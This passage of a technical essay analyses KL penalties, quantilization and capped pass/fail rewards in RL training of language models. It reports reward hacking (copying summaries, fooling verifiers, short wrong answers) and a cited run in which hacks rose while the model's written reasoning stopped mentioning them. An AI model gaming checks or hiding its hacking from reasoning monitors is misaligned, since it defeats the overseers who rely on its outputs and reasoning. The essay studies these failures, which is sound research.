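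These choices reflect a judgment about the rewards. Lambert writes in *Over Optimization* that overoptimization is unavoidable with a learned reward model because the reward is only an approximation. The lecture describes verifiable rewards as much less prone to it. It shows a run on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, with no penalty, in which the reward climbed over about a million episodes while the KL divergence rose and then fluctuated. Lambert calls this a healthy shape. A policy that had found a way to fool its verifier could produce the same two curves, so judging them healthy depends on knowing that the verifier is hard to fool.

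When training agents, engineers now worry more about drift between the policy that generates responses and the policy being trained. A task with 20 or more turns can take so long that the policy changes before it ends, and the software that generates responses may calculate slightly different probabilities from the software that trains on them. In TMax, instabilities were absent in tasks with fewer than 5 turns and grew once tasks ran past 10. Several recipes exclude tokens from training when the two policies differ too much on them. Like PPO clipping, this limits change from a recent policy but not the total distance from the starting model.

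### Was it quantilization by accident?

Some alignment writers describe the KL penalty as quantilization that the field adopted by accident. On this account, engineers kept the policy near a fairly safe distribution only because the model otherwise produced incoherent text. The safety benefit could then disappear once engineers no longer need the penalty to keep the text fluent.

The 2019 experiments partly support this. Without the penalty, the policy trained for happy text wrote strings such as "easily easily easily". But Ziegler and colleagues also used the penalty to keep the policy's responses varied and to prevent the policy from moving too far from the range where the reward model was valid. That last purpose is close to the reason for quantilizing, so "accident" is too strong. However, Ziegler and colleagues did not choose their targets to bound the probability of a rare disaster.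 Lambert's textbook explains the penalty as a way to stay close to the starting model's style.

Even an exact quantilizer would have offered little protection at those KL divergences. A quantilizer with a KL divergence of 6 nats picks from the top 1 in 400 responses, and one with 10 nats picks from the top 1 in 22,000.

A bug in one training run showed that a KL penalty can keep a model's text fluent without constraining its content. The bug flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the policy optimized for low ratings while staying close to natural language. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the policy soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. A quantilizer at 10 nats ($q \approx 1/22{,}000$) could have done the same if at least one in 22,000 of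 the original model's continuations had been explicit. A quantilizer with $q=0.1$ could have made explicit text at most ten times as common as it was in the original model.

The summarizing policies show a less obvious weakness. They learned to copy, taking 71% of their sentences on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles straight from the source. Labelers preferred these summaries to ones written by people 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles, and Ziegler and colleagues suspect that labelers were relying on a quick check for copying. Copying did help accuracy, since 29 of 30 news summaries were accurate, compared with 6 of 30 from the starting model. But the starting model already copied some of the time, and making a fairly common behavior universal incurs only a small KL penalty.

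The comparison with quantilizers works much better for pass/fail rewards. Suppose the reference policy passes a given prompt's check with probability $p$. For a response that passes, the KL-penalized optimum has a density ratio of

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=\frac{e^{1/\beta}}{1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}}\ \le\ \frac1p$$

As $\beta$ shrinks, this ratio approaches $1/p$ and the ratio for failing responses approaches 0, so the optimum becomes a quantilizer whose $q$ is the pass rate. If the reference policy passes half the time, no response becomes more than twice as likely, however small the penalty. The general bound for capped rewards, $e^{1/\beta}$, is far looser because it also covers graded rewards, under which a disastrous response might be the only one to get the maximum reward.

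Without a penalty, every policy that always passes scores equally well. One such policy keeps the passing responses in their original proportions, and another always gives the same harmful response that passes. Developers have removed the penalty from the kind of training where even a very small penalty would, at the optimum, have produced a quantilizer. A quantilizer would still have given only weak protection on hard problems. If 1 in 512 responses passes, the probability of a disastrous response that passes could rise 512-fold, from one in a million to about 0.05%.

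Training may keep a model near its starting point even without a penalty for moving away. Lambert's lecture cites Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning tends to reach the high-reward policies closest to the original in KL divergence. The lecture also describes an experiment on visual navigation with changed rules, in which reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning cut it to 1.3%. Staying close to the original helps preserve old abilities but offers less assurance against hacking, because the nearest way to pass a check may be a hack. If each response had its own adjustable score, the first gradient step would raise the score of every passing response in proportion to its current probability. A hack three times as common as the honest solution would get three times the increase, and without a penalty nothing would restore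 the original proportions.

### Pass/fail rewards as a natural experiment

A pass/fail reward is the strictest form of reward cap, since every accepted answer earns 1 and nothing earns more. Models trained this way still hack, so a cap is not enough to prevent hacking.

Combined with GRPO, such a reward has a stopping point. When one response in a group of eight passes, its advantage is 2.65. When seven pass, each gets 0.38, and when all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the prompt stops changing the policy. An alignment theorist might welcome this as satisficing, but the developers of GLM-4.5 saw it as a waste of computation. Their second stage of reasoning training switched to problems that the model failed in all of 8 attempts but solved at least once in 512. In a test on a smaller model, scores in competition mathematics kept rising after the switch, but leveled off when training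 stayed with moderately hard problems. The stopping point therefore applies only to individual problems, and the curriculum moves on to ones that have not reached it.

A capped reward also favors hacks most on hard problems, because a model may fool the checker more often than it solves the problem honestly. *GLM-4.5* reports that all its second-stage problems had verified correct answers. This keeps the model from being rewarded for matching a wrong answer key, but it wouldn't detect a right answer that the model reached illegitimately.

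Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. During the run, solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while words about hacking in the model's written reasoning became 61% less common. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks rose in proportion to these features, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common.

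Google analyzed this run to estimate what happens when training acts on a model's written reasoning. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions in the first run. An engineer who used mentions of hacking to decide when to stop the first run would have seen what looked like steady improvement while the hacking got worse.

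This run does not prove that pass/fail rewards fail. The passage Cheng quotes does not specify the task reward, which may have been graded or combined with other rewards.

Other reports describe little or no hacking. *Olmo 3* found no overoptimization after dropping the KL term. *GLM-4.5* reports no clear evidence of hacking in up to about 1,000 steps of training on instruction-following, where an outside benchmark rose along with the reward. It credits the combination of fixed rules, a reward model and a model that writes critiques, so the result is weak evidence about caps. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. A cap that was already in place can't explain a later drop, but better tests, different data or new penalties could.

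One clear case of hacking under a capped reward is enough to refute the claim that a cap is sufficient to prevent hacking, even without a comparison run. Yuan and colleagues report such a case, in which training on three bounded rewards produced short, well-formatted wrong answers. The claim that a cap or a KL penalty *reduces* hacking is harder to settle from practice, because developers change the data, the checks and the algorithm together from one model to the next, and any of these could explain a low rate of hacking. Among these recipes, only TMax comes with a comparison that isolates the KL penalty, and that comparison measured reward and collapse, not hacking.

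### Where a limit would cost least

Developers have a serious reason to resist a limit that covers all of training. Suppose the trained policy may make no response more than 100 times as likely as it was under the reference policy. If the reference policy solves a problem once in 512 attempts, the trained policy can solve it at most about 20% of the time. GLM-4.5's second stage used problems about that hard, and training on them is valuable because it can teach a model to reliably solve problems it rarely solved before.

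Limiting optimization has a smaller downside if engineers do it only for rewards they have reason to distrust. Ackermann and colleagues' results support this approach, since a KL penalty helped when a weak language model graded the mathematics but not when a rule checked it. GRPO keeps the penalty separate from the reward, so engineers could set the penalty's weight for each kind of prompt, using none where answers are checked exactly and a heavy one where a learned model judges them.

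They would have to sort the rewards by how easily a model can fool them, and the form of a reward is a poor guide to that. GLM-4.5's training in function calling, where the model calls outside software, used two rewards, each either 0 or 1. The first is 1 only if the call matches the correct one in its name, parameters and every other field. The second is 1 if the model completes a longer task, as determined by preset rules or a language-model judge. Such a judge is much easier to fool than an exact-match check, even though both rewards have the same maximum.

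Using different penalty weights for different tasks also can't fully separate their effects, because the same parameters produce every response. A model that learns to game tests on unpenalized programming tasks could carry that habit into its answers to other prompts, and the penalty would counteract it only on the prompts where it applies.

GLM-4.5's developers already target known faults in a similar way. In the last stage of training, they collected prompts likely to trigger mixed languages, excessive repetition or formatting mistakes, and penalized those faults directly. The faults often occurred in less than 1% of outputs, too rarely for general training to correct them efficiently. These penalties help keep text fluent, as the KL penalty used to. They work because the developers knew which faults to look for and could find prompts that produce them, whereas a quantilizer's guarantee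 also covers faults that nobody has identified.
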